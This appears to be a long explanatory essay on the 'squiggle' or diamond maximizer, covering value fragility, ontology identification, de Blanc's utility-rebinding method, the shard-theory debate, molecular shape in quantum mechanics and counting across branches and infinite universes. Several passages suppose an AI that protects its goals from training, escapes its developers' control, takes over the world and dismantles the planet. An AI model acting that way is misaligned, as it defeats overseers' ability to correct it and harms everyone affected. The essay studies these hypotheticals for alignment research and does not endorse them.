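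In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith questions the argument that values slightly different from ours would lead to a worthless future. Yudkowsky's examples include a future without boredom, in which minds replay one perfect experience forever, and a future in which people live in pleasant simulations and have no contact with reality. The argument is that two standards that agree on ordinary cases can disagree completely about the outcome when someone optimizes hard for one of them. But some of Carlsmith's friends think that replaying the perfect experience would be fine. If small differences ruin everything, then those friends are paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view, and two hedonists with slightly different theories of pleasure are paperclip maximizers to each other. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If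 so, a small difference in values isn't enough to make a future worthless, and it matters how large the difference between people and a trained AI would be.

Yudkowsky seems to have moved away from near misses. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, he says that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old argument because current technology is too crude to produce an AI with almost all human values. He expects developers to get parts of the goal roughly right for the situations in training, but he also expects the AI to find that something far from what anyone hoped for satisfies those parts best.

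Whether the result is worthless therefore depends on what training does, which the counting argument did not settle. *Cosmopolitan value* makes a claim about agents with random utility functions, but nobody trains an AI by drawing a utility function at random. MacAskill agrees that the best futures are easy to miss, and *Better Futures* (2025) has a section headed "Eutopia is fragile". But in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that even an AI that took over could have a wide range of possible goals, some much better than others, and that it might keep some of the character its developers had tried to give it.

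The squiggle example can't help decide between these views, because squiggles are worthless by definition. People do disagree about whether paperclips have value. When DataPacRat (2013) asked *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, one reader preferred the paperclips to an empty universe, because they would at least be a sign that humans had once existed.

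## What happens to a goal about atoms when atoms turn out to have parts?

A goal about molecules avoids the problem that people decide what counts as a paperclip, but it relies on the agent's understanding of physics, which can change. Yudkowsky's test case is the *diamond maximizer*, an agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* scores one point for each carbon atom whose electrons bond it to exactly four other carbon atoms, which is nearly the rule from the earlier example of boulders and dust. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems so precisely defined. If an attempt to specify human values fails, one can always blame the complexity of those values, but that excuse isn't available for diamond. He argues that even with unlimited computing power, the designers wouldn't know how to write the program.

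Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons. The designers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. Carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else. Even if the designers knew all of this, they might not be able to find the diamond inside the agent's model of the world, because a model can predict everything that diamonds do without any part labelled "diamond".

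### An agent that can believe only in atoms

AIXI, the idealized agent that AIXI-tl approximates, shows how hard it can be to locate diamonds in an agent's model of the world. AIXI considers every computer program that might produce its observations and rewards from its actions, and relies on the ones that have predicted well. Suppose one of these programs perfectly predicts the pictures from a webcam. The designers know what its output means because it has to match the webcam's. They don't know what the rest of the program means, so they can't use it to count diamonds. They could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but then it would arrange for its webcam to show it those pictures.

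Yudkowsky's imaginary repair is AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist might have pictured them around 1900. Each simulated atom has a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The designers can now define the goal as a count of the type 6 atoms whose list contains exactly four atoms of type 6. The agent can compute this count for any future it simulates.

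Then AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. It has to find an arrangement of classical atoms that would produce these results, and the simplest is a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent therefore concludes that the world it sees is a simulation. Simulated carbon doesn't count toward its goal, so it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside, where it thinks the computer is. Arbital says, though, that it isn't obvious what the agent would actually do.

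An agent that believed in quantum physics but didn't care about quantum worlds would behave in the same way. Let $P(h)$ be the probability of a hypothesis $h$, and $U(h,a)$ the utility of taking action $a$ if $h$ is true. The value of the action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\text{atomic } h} P(h)\,U(h,a) \;+ \sum_{\text{quantum } h} P(h)\,U(h,a).$$

For AIXI-atomic, the quantum sum is zero because it gives quantum hypotheses zero probability. Another agent might give them a total probability of 0.999999 but assign the same utility $k$ to every quantum outcome. Its quantum sum is $0.999999\,k$ whatever it does, so it too chooses only by the atomic sum. In effect, both agents want only diamonds made of fundamental carbon, which don't exist.

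A squiggle maximizer that lost interest in the visible universe could still be dangerous. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, reproduces a ranking by the researcher Stuart Armstrong of the ways an ontological crisis could go. Armstrong rated the danger "low" if the new utility function is so scrambled that the AI can't influence it, and highest if the function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, since people would find the change hard to detect. But the agent is harmless only if it has no influence at all. One that expects its actions to matter in a millionth of cases will act for the sake of those cases, and may well want more resources to do so.

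### Six protons, and how many neutrons?

A more sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamond. Yudkowsky calls the problem of getting an agent to do this *utility rebinding*. People do it without noticing, as jewellers did when they continued to value diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus.

Rebinding still involves choices, because nuclei with six protons can have different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, which make it heavier, but it forms the same bonds. The old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, because the old model had no neutrons. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but whoever wrote it already knew about neutrons. The definition also follows relativity in measuring how long a diamond lasts by a clock that travels with the atom. At 60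 per cent of the speed of light, a diamond counts for only 0.8 of a year for each year that passes on Earth. A goal written in 1900 as "diamond-years" would not have specified which clock to use.

Yudkowsky compares the carbon-14 question to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts, but smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. People can't decide how much to care about chimpanzees from anatomy alone, so they draw on many other considerations. A diamond maximizer might need equally complicated considerations to decide what counts as carbon, so a one-line goal can require long additions once the things it refers to turn out to have parts.

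The comparison is logically fair, but whether the agent accepts carbon-14 makes very little practical difference. Carbon-14 makes up about one in a trillion of the carbon atoms in the air, and half of any sample decays within 5,730 years. Carbon-13 is stable but makes up only about 1 per cent of natural carbon. An agent that rejected both would make roughly 1 per cent less diamond and would still take the planet apart. Rebinding matters more when different readings of the goal would lead the agent to build different things.

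Some changes of theory are much easier to handle than others, and Pärnpuu argues that people have treated several problems as one. The easiest cases come with a *bridge law*, a statement that links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one, as the molecular theory of heat links temperature to the motion of molecules. Cases where one old category corresponds to several new ones, as carbon does, are harder. The hardest cases involve theories so different that they share no terms in which to state a translation.

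### De Blanc's method

De Blanc published a formula for rebinding in 2011, though only for very small worlds, so Arbital's remark that nobody has even a candidate formula is a little too strong. In his models, the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. Another table, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new.

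The agent has a utility function $U$ on the old states and needs one on the new states. De Blanc's idea is to find a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and to value a new state by looking up the old state it corresponds to. The new utility function is then $U \circ \phi$, meaning "apply $\phi$, then $U$". The map can be uncertain and divide a new state $s$ among several old states $t$, in which case the agent takes the average:

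$$(U\circ\phi)(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U(t).$$

There are endless possible maps, so de Blanc sets some requirements. The map should depend on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone calls the states. If the models are identical except for the names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To simulate a step of the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model, lets the old model take the step, and translates the result back. Ideally,

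$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_0^x \approx \phi\, T_1^x\, \phi^{-1}.$$

Observations don't need translating back, because the agent has the same sensors as before. For them the conditions are

$$A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_0 \approx A_1\,\phi^{-1}.$$

(De Blanc's text asks for exactly this, but the formula he prints has an extra map in each sensor term, and the tables then have the wrong dimensions.) He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that really follow another. The best pair of maps makes the total as small as possible:

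$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk off the end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Then it learns the corridor has five places.

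De Blanc ran a simple computer search ten times and kept the best map. It matches the two leftmost new places with the two leftmost old ones, and the two rightmost new places with the two rightmost old ones. It divides the middle place almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second place and 0.496 for the old third. Only the fifth place corresponds to the old right end, so the new utilities are $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$ and the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would have said.

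The translation is much worse in the middle of the corridor. A step to the right from the middle place always leads to the fourth place, but if the agent works out that step through its old model, it gives the fourth place a probability of only 36 per cent and the fifth 50 per cent. The goal is still preserved because it concerns a place that the agent can recognize. In the new model, the fifth place always looks like the right end, and $A_0\phi$ can match this only if $\phi$ sends the fifth place entirely to the old right end. The sensor terms alone would be enough to preserve the goal.

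Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, which looks just like the second. The utility of each new place would be the probability that it corresponds to the old third place, which gives $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$. The agent would walk to the fourth place and would value the middle place about half as much. The fourth place is one step from the right end, as the old third place was. But the old third place was also two steps from the left end, as the middle place is now, and the agent's old goal didn't specify which distance mattered.

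### Carbon splits in two

The same method gives a reasonable answer for isotopes, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the old model has two states for a carbon atom, in diamond (worth 1) and not in diamond (worth 0). The new model has four, since the atom can be carbon-12 or carbon-14 in either position. If both isotopes respond in the same way to everything the agent does, and the agent's sensors detect only whether the atom is in diamond, $\phi$ maps both isotopes in diamond to "in diamond". A carbon-14 atom in diamond is therefore worth 1, the same as a carbon-12 atom in diamond.

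The answer is less secure if the agent also owns a scale. Suppose that in the old model carbon atoms weigh 12 units and nitrogen atoms weigh 14. A carbon-14 atom weighs as much as nitrogen but bonds like carbon, so the old model has to treat one of the two readings as a mistake. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability it gives to a wrong weight, and $\delta$ the probability it gives to a wrong report about bonds. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it gives this pair of readings a probability of $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ for a carbon atom and $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ for a nitrogen atom. The sensor term favours carbon when

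$$\varepsilon(1-\delta) > (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon > \delta.$$

So as far as the sensors are concerned, a heavy diamond is diamond if the agent used to trust its scale less than its instrument for detecting bonds. This is a strange way to decide what to fill the universe with. (If the old model had ruled out both mistakes completely, every possible map would have an infinite mismatch, and the method couldn't choose between them.)

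### States the old model never had

Isotopes at least resemble something in the old model, but new physics can also make possible things that the old model had no room for. Classical atoms never change from one element into another, so the highest possible score in the old model was $C$, one point for every carbon atom in reach. An agent that studies nuclear physics learns that stars make carbon from helium and that it could do the same. Carbon is about half a per cent of the ordinary matter in our galaxy by mass, so an agent that turned nearly all of that matter into carbon could make about two hundred times as much diamond.

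Any diamond maximizer worth the name would want to do this, but an agent that applied de Blanc's method to whole worlds would not. The numbers $\phi(t \mid s)$ for a given new state add up to 1, so the utility of a new state is always an average of old utilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) \le \max_t U(t) = C.$$

A galaxy with $200C$ atoms in diamond therefore scores no higher than one with $C$, so the agent has no reason to build the fusion reactors.

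The designers could apply the method to one atom at a time, as in the isotope example, and add up the results. The agent would then want the reactors. But suppose deeper physics allows a structure that bonds to its neighbours just as carbon does but has a thousandth of the mass. If $\phi$ maps this structure to "carbon in diamond", the agent can get a thousand times as many points from the same material, and it will fill the galaxy with that structure instead of diamond. If $\phi$ maps it to something worth no points, the agent will make ordinary diamond. The outcome depends on how $\phi$ maps a structure that the designers had no reason to consider when they wrote the goal.

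According to Arbital, any crisp definition of diamond will do if it has no "unforeseen maximum" at something people wouldn't regard as diamond. This is hard to check when the possible maxima include things nobody has thought of. De Blanc saw this difficulty and ended by asking, without answering, how an agent should generalize a utility function that covers only some of the states in its model.

Newer mathematics offers a firmer guarantee, but only for familiar things. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a concept in one agent's model must also be present in another's. Take an unobserved quantity $\Lambda$, such as the temperature of a gas, and two sets of observations, such as measurements of two distant parts of the gas. The quantity is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

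- Either set of observations is enough to work out $\Lambda$.
- Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither set gives any further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if another model predicts the same observations and has a quantity $\Lambda'$ that accounts for every connection between the two sets, then $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda'$. Because $\Lambda$ can be worked out from either set, the information about it connects the two sets, so $\Lambda'$ must contain that information. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee.

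If being diamond is a natural latent, because any chip of a crystal reveals what the rest is made of, then a better theory that accounts for the same chips must contain diamond in some form, which supports rebinding. But the theorem requires the two models to agree about the observations in question, so it covers the ordinary diamonds that both models get right. In the approximate version of the theorem, the old concept may be slightly uncertain given the new one, and that uncertainty is averaged over states, weighted by their probability. If the only question is whether something is diamond, a state with probability $p$ adds at most $p$ bits to the average, so a state with probability $10^{-30}$ could leave the question completely open and add at most $10^{-30}$ bits. An agent that only watched the world would probably never encounter such a state, but a maximizer will build one if doing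 so scores well.

### Does the agent have to rescue its goal?

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends that, by default, people who learn that something they value consists of something else should feel about the parts as they felt about the whole. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. Its members could mourn that heat does not exist, or they could conclude that the moving particles *are* the heat and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

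Yudkowsky says outright that this advice is normative, not descriptive. He considers one agent that has dropped warmth from its values and another that now values the motion of particles. Both are consistent and neither wants to become the other, so a confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. He argues for rescuing warmth by appealing to the intuitions of confused humans, who would mostly rather not end up valuing nothing.

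A diamond maximizer may not have those intuitions. AIXI-atomic disregarded every diamond in the visible world and made no mistake by its own standards. Agents have a reason to protect their goals, as Gandhi would by refusing the pill, but that doesn't help here, because an agent that refuses to change its goal still has to decide whether counting nuclei is the old goal or a new one. Even for people, the advice doesn't always give an answer. Yudkowsky says that a species that had always treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as the same thing might decide to value both kinds, or might change its mind about one of them.

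Another response is to give up the assumption that makes rebinding necessary. Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, criticized the view that a rational agent must assign utilities to complete physical descriptions of the universe. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), he proposed that it assign them to events, meaning anything the agent can think about, such as "there is a diamond in this box". Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The agent never needs a complete description of the world, and there may not even be one. Its values only have to fit together. If $E$ and $F$ can't both happen,

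$$P(E \text{ or } F)\;U(E \text{ or } F) = P(E)\,U(E) + P(F)\,U(F).$$

An agent like this doesn't lose its goal when it discovers neutrons, because the goal was never about the smallest things in its model. But it must now divide "diamond" into "diamond with carbon-12" and "diamond with carbon-14", and the rule barely limits how it values each. If an atom in diamond is worth 1 on average and one in a trillion is carbon-14, valuing a carbon-14 atom at 1,000 raises the average by about a billionth, which the agent can offset by valuing carbon-12 a billionth less. The rule also allows it to value carbon-14 at zero, since it permits nearly any value for rare events. An agent that valued carbon-14 at 1,000 would start manufacturing it.

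A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the problem is real, but thought the proposal offered "some hint of a solution at best". The proposal doesn't specify what language the events are in or how their values change with evidence. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents in physical worlds that keeps the utility function but has restrictions of its own.

### Is the problem an artifact of the example?

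Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments on Arbital's article. He called the problem "an artifact of the toy example of diamond-maximization". Diamond is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. Everyone agrees that this approach is hopeless for human values, and he thought it almost as clearly hopeless for diamond. A realistic agent would learn what a word refers to from experience, and it could relearn this in the same way after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. He added that Bostrom had independently arrived at the same objection, and that people at MIRI, when pressed, turned to a subtler justification that he had never seen in print.

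Christiano is right about AIXI-atomic. It fails because its designers ruled out any hypothesis containing something smaller than an atom, and nobody trains a neural network under that restriction. He did grant that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, and some of his later work deals with a similar one. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. The approach is to find gliders in a model by looking for whatever explains why certain of its outputs occur together, without describing a glider in advance.

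His objection is less convincing for things nobody has seen. A process that learned "diamond" from examples can find those examples again in a new model, but it has to extrapolate to anything unlike them. The examples don't determine how it should do so, just as the labelled smiles didn't determine whether a molecular smiley counts.

### A diamond goal that nobody wrote down

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner sketches how training might give an AI a lasting interest in diamonds. Developers would start with a large network that has learned about the world from other data and already has a concept of diamond. They would reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Because the network already has the concept, Turner expects training to attach a drive to it, roughly "if there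 is a diamond nearby, go to it". He calls such a drive a *shard*. The AI would steer towards typical diamonds, as people do, so nobody would have to decide what purity or molecular arrangement counts as diamond.

In Turner's account, the AI's drive to make diamonds gets stronger because it keeps earning reward, and the AI keeps its concept of a diamond as it learns more about the world. Once the AI understands its own training, it protects the drive, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds. The AI also ends up with drives for power, reward and winning games, but it still takes over the world and makes a great many diamonds. Turner wasn't trying to produce a pure diamond maximizer, which he considers "anti-natural".

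Soares disagreed in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (Soares, 2022). He argued that a robot rewarded only for reaching diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks which did teach it to think would also give it goals unrelated to diamonds. It might come to like glittering things, stones in fancy cuts, or being close to a diamond. Nobody could predict which of its drives would remain once it thought about them and resolved their conflicts. Similarly, people who enjoy mocking their opponents may also feel slightly uneasy about it, and after reflection they may keep the weaker feeling rather than the stronger one.

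Turner asked why the AI should have these other drives instead of a drive for diamonds, rather than alongside one. If it had a strong drive for diamonds when it settled its final goals, that drive would push it to reject any settlement that led to no diamonds. A commenter doubted that all drives have equal influence. The ones connected to planning and reflection might lead the AI to treat the rest as people treat an urge to eat ice cream, as something to work around rather than a moral principle.

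Turner's argument gives a good reason why an AI wouldn't knowingly trade diamonds for something else, as long as the AI can still tell which plans lead to diamonds. But a change of ontology can alter what the AI recognizes as diamond, and then a plan to make something else may look like a plan to make diamonds. Turner lists this among his open questions, with an example that needs no new physics. An AI that believes it is a robot learns that it is a program running on a server farm, and it is then unclear what "being near diamonds" means to it.

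In a footnote, Turner thinks the AI would not search for things that activate its diamond concept unusually strongly, the way some images that look like noise to people activate a model's concept of a smiling face. Someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for ways to trick themselves into believing they are, because they can see that the plan involves no friends. That seems right for an AI that can separately check whether something is a diamond. But with the lightweight carbon substitute, the AI may have no separate check, because its best account of what it wants is the same concept that gives the substitute a high score.

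### From written goals to learned ones

When designers write a goal by hand, what they meant by "diamond" is the standard for rebinding it correctly, and an agent could in principle work out what they meant or ask them. But Arbital points out that an agent that has lost track of carbon might also lose track of "the programmers", if its definition of programmers mentions carbon. A squiggle maximizer's goal comes from training, like the one in Turner's story. Nobody meant anything by it, so there is no correct way to rebind it, and we can only ask what the AI will in fact do.

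The AI is also likely to change how it represents things long before anyone discovers new physics. A realistic agent thinks about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry, and it may find a better way to represent molecules at any time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes two networks that make the same predictions in different ways. A simple one might treat a diamond as a basic object that stays the same over time, while a more complex one might derive this from detailed physics. As a network grows from the simple kind into the complex kind, whatever responded to the basic object needs something new to respond to. During training, reward can repair the connection each time it breaks, at least for the things that training includes, but nothing outside the AI will repair it after the AI has escaped its developers'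 control.

A learned goal is also less likely to stop assigning values. De Blanc's agent has no utility for new states until somebody supplies a map, but the part of a neural network that responds to kinked molecules will produce a number for any input, including one it has never received before. The goal might therefore be well defined in the formal sense, with a value for every outcome the AI can represent, and still assign values unrelated to kinks.

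This may seldom matter for molecules made of ordinary atoms. Human chemists still think in atoms and bonds a century after quantum mechanics because doing so works, and a far more capable AI would probably keep a similar level of description for everyday use. A goal defined at that level could survive almost any discovery about what lies underneath. A problem would arise if the AI found something that scored higher than any kinked molecule under its chemical model but was something else entirely according to its physical model. A designer would call this an error in the chemical model. The AI might agree, or it might start building the thing. Its training would have given it no reason to prefer either response.

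## Can copies of a molecule be counted in quantum physics and cosmology?

An AI could have trouble counting molecules even without discovering new physics, because quantum mechanics and cosmology as physicists know them already make the count uncertain. The best-known claim to the contrary comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the only goals an AI's designers could currently program that are "guaranteed to remain truly well-defined" are those expressed "in terms of physical quantities alone", such as energy, entropy and arrangements of particles. As a contrasting example, he imagined an AI built to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, and then learns that there are no souls. Tegmark thought the same could happen to a goal like making human life more meaningful.

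A squiggle is an arrangement of particles, so a squiggle maximizer would seem to have this guarantee. But Tegmark was more cautious elsewhere in the paper. When he listed candidate goals, he wrote only that they "appear likely" to be rigorously definable. He thought a truly well-defined goal would specify where every particle should be at the end of time, "quantum effects aside", and he doubted that time has a clear end. One goal on his list is to maximize the fraction of all matter that takes the form of some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*, which is a different thing from maximizing the number of organisms. (He wasn't recommending any of these goals. He expected an AI with a rigorously defined goal to do better at it by eliminating people.)

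### One equation for two molecules

Ethanol is the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether is a gas used in spray cans. A molecule of either has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, or nine nuclei and 26 electrons. In ethanol, the oxygen sits between a carbon and a hydrogen, while in dimethyl ether it sits between the two carbons. Chemists call such molecules *isomers*.

A quantum description of a molecule starts from its Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy:

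$$H = T_{\text{nuclei}} + T_{\text{electrons}} + \sum_{i<j} \frac{q_i q_j}{4\pi\epsilon_0\, r_{ij}}.$$

The two $T$ terms are the energy of motion. The sum adds up the electrical attraction or repulsion between every pair of particles, where the $q$'s are their charges and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between them. To write this down, a physicist needs to know only how many particles there are and what their masses and charges are. Those are the same for ethanol and dimethyl ether, so the two molecules have the same Hamiltonian. Solving the Schrödinger equation,

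$$H\Psi = E\Psi,$$

gives the states $\Psi$ that have a definite energy $E$. The squared size of $\Psi$ gives the probability of finding the particles in each possible arrangement.

Chemists almost never solve this equation directly. They use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons. They hold the nuclei still in one arrangement, calculate the energy of the electrons around them, and repeat this for many other arrangements. The result is a landscape with a valley wherever an arrangement is stable. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are two valleys in the same landscape. Chemists then add the motion of the nuclei back in. According to Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, there is no recipe for choosing which arrangements to start from, so chemists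 rely on experience and intuition.

In 1978, the theoretical chemist Guy Woolley published "Must a Molecule Have a Shape?" As *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026) summarizes his observation, the full Hamiltonian stays the same if one rotates the whole molecule or swaps two identical nuclei, and the exact energy states inherit these symmetries. An isolated molecule in one of these states therefore has no definite bond angles or geometry. For example, a chemist would say that one of ethanol's six hydrogens is attached to the oxygen and the other five to carbon. In an exact energy state, each of the six is equally likely to be the one near the oxygen, so all six have the same average distance from it. Computational chemists avoid this by treating the nuclei as identifiable. In *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?*, Sutcliffe and Woolley (2020) consider this somewhat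 at odds with then treating the motion of the nuclei as quantum mechanical.

Two molecules can share an equation and still be easy to tell apart, just as "stop" and "pots" are different words with the same letters. The Hamiltonian describes the particles and forces but not the arrangement, which belongs to the state $\Psi$, so an agent that wanted ethanol would have to look there. The agent's task is harder when the state has no definite arrangement.

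### Shape and the measurement problem

Quantum mechanics allows a *superposition*, a state that combines several arrangements at once. When somebody measures the system, they find just one of them. Explaining this is the *measurement problem*, and Franklin and Seifert (2021), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that the puzzle about molecular shape is a case of it. They use an earlier formulation by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which three statements can't all be true:

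- The quantum state is a complete description of the system.
- It always changes according to the Schrödinger equation.
- Measurements have definite outcomes.

Their main example is styrene, which has eight carbons and eight hydrogens, as do cubane and several other molecules. On their account, the lowest energy state for those particles is a superposition of all the isomers, but chemists observe styrene or cubane, never a superposition of them. Each solution to the measurement problem rejects one of the three statements and describes molecules differently. The many-worlds interpretation denies that measurements have single outcomes. On this view, an isolated molecule generally has no definite structure, but contact with its surroundings very quickly splits the state into branches that hardly affect one another, each containing a molecule with a definite structure. In the de Broglie–Bohm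 theory, the quantum state is incomplete because particles also have positions at all times, but the particles in an isolated molecule may not be arranged the way chemists would expect.

Lombardi and colleagues object that a symmetric state would have to contain every mathematically possible isomer with equal probability, whereas chemists find only a few. This objection seems too strong for the isomers ethanol and dimethyl ether. Rotating a molecule, reflecting it or swapping identical nuclei never turns one into the other, so symmetry doesn't require them to be equally likely. Ethanol has the lower energy, so the lowest-energy state should be almost entirely ethanol. The objection works better for *chiral* molecules, which come in left- and right-handed versions. Reflection turns one version into the other, and the exact lowest-energy state contains both equally. Lombardi and colleagues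 also rightly point out that learning that a molecule is left-handed doesn't settle where its nuclei are, because many arrangements are left-handed.

Some newer work recovers a shape from the full quantum theory without holding the nuclei still, at least for a very small molecule. *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure* (Lang, Cezar and colleagues, 2024) defines a structure as a "sufficiently compact high-probability region", meaning a group of similar arrangements the nuclei are likely to be in. Lang and colleagues tested this on a molecule of three heavy-hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They drew 3 million samples from its full quantum state, took every hundredth one, and rotated these to line up as well as possible. The most typical arrangement was an almost perfect equilateral triangle, with sides only about 2 per cent longer than in the usual approximation. They acknowledge that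 why chiral molecules turn up in only one version is still an open problem. The definition also doesn't settle how compact is "sufficiently" compact.

### Counting across quantum branches

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, an agent that makes squiggles also has to decide how to add them up across branches. Each branch $b$ has a weight $w_b$, and the weights add up to 1. They play the part of probabilities: an outcome with a weight of 0.9 is the one that people see about nine times in ten. If branch $b$ contains $N_b$ squiggles, the agent could use either of these totals:

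$$U_{\text{weight}} = \sum_b w_b N_b, \qquad U_{\text{number}} = \sum_b N_b.$$

Counting by weight and counting by number often favor the same choice. Suppose an agent faces the earlier choice between 100 for certain and a fair coin toss for 300, this time with squiggles and a quantum coin. By weight, the toss is worth 150 and the safe option 100. By number, the toss gives 300 in total and the safe option 200, since there would be 100 in each of two branches if the agent tossed the coin without betting on it. The agent bets under either method. The methods disagree if the coin is biased so that the branch with 300 squiggles has a weight of only 0.01. The bet is then worth 3 by weight, so an agent that counts by weight refuses it, while one that counts by number still compares 300 with 200 and accepts.

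The number-counter would also find that it can multiply its squiggles without making any. Each fair toss doubles the number of branches, and every branch inherits the squiggles that already exist. A hundred and fifty tosses multiply the total by

$$2^{150} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{45}.$$

Our galaxy contains roughly $10^{44}$ grams of ordinary matter. For the number-counter, turning all of it into squiggles, instead of a single gram, would increase the total by less than 150 quantum coin tosses would, because each toss doubles the total. The number-counter would therefore build as many quantum coin-tossing machines as it could and run them as fast as possible. The weight-counter would build squiggle factories, because splitting a branch of weight $w$ that contains $N$ squiggles does not change its weighted total: if $w = w_1 + w_2$, then $w_1 N + w_2 N = wN$.

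The physics strongly favours the weight-counter. Branches have no sharp boundaries, and the philosopher David Wallace, a leading defender of many worlds, holds that there is no fact about how many there are. The same state can be divided more or less finely, which changes the number-counter's total but not the weight-counter's. The weight-counter's total also equals what an agent in a single world would get by treating the weights as ordinary probabilities, so a weight-counter can mostly ignore which interpretation is true. Arbital's definition of diamond refers to the "amount of measure" in which carbon is bonded, which is a weight, although it leaves the exact definition to the reader.

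### An infinite universe

Cosmologists don't know whether space is infinite, but their measurements are compatible with it. If space is infinite and matter is spread through it in much the same way everywhere, then anything that has some chance of forming in a large enough region forms infinitely many times, including squiggles. The total number of squiggles is then infinite before the agent does anything, and it is still infinite if the agent adds $10^{60}$ more. An agent that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

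One repair is to count only the squiggles in the part of the universe that the agent can affect. The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. The agent's reach is therefore finite, as far as anyone knows. Tegmark's list suggests maximizing the share of all matter that is in squiggles instead. In a finite universe with a fixed amount of matter, the two rules rank plans the same way, because the share is the total divided by a constant.

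In an infinite universe they come apart. The agent that counts what it can reach will fill its part of the universe with squiggles. The agent that cares about the share can change only a finite amount out of an infinite amount, so the share stays the same and the agent has no reason to build anything. (It would have a reason again if it regarded its own choice as settling what its exact copies elsewhere do, since an infinite universe would contain infinitely many of those.)

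The share also gives odd results in a finite universe if the agent can get rid of matter, since a single squiggle in an otherwise empty universe would have a share of 100 per cent. If one tonne of matter out of ten is squiggles, turning a second tonne into squiggles raises the share from 10 to 20 per cent, but so does getting rid of five tonnes of the other matter. The agent might therefore throw things into black holes, provided that matter in a black hole no longer counts.

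The share of an infinite collection that has some property can also depend on the order of counting. Half of all whole numbers are even if one counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If one takes two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), the count still reaches every whole number, but the share that is even approaches a third. Cosmologists face a version of this difficulty, called the measure problem, in theories where inflation produces new regions of space forever.

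Counting only what is in reach doesn't entirely avoid infinity either. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that some undiscovered physics would let it make infinitely many squiggles. The expected total is then

$$10^{-12} \times \infty = \infty,$$

and every plan that keeps this chance open has the same infinite value. A cap on how much squiggles can be worth would solve the problem, but the usual definition of a squiggle maximizer has no cap.

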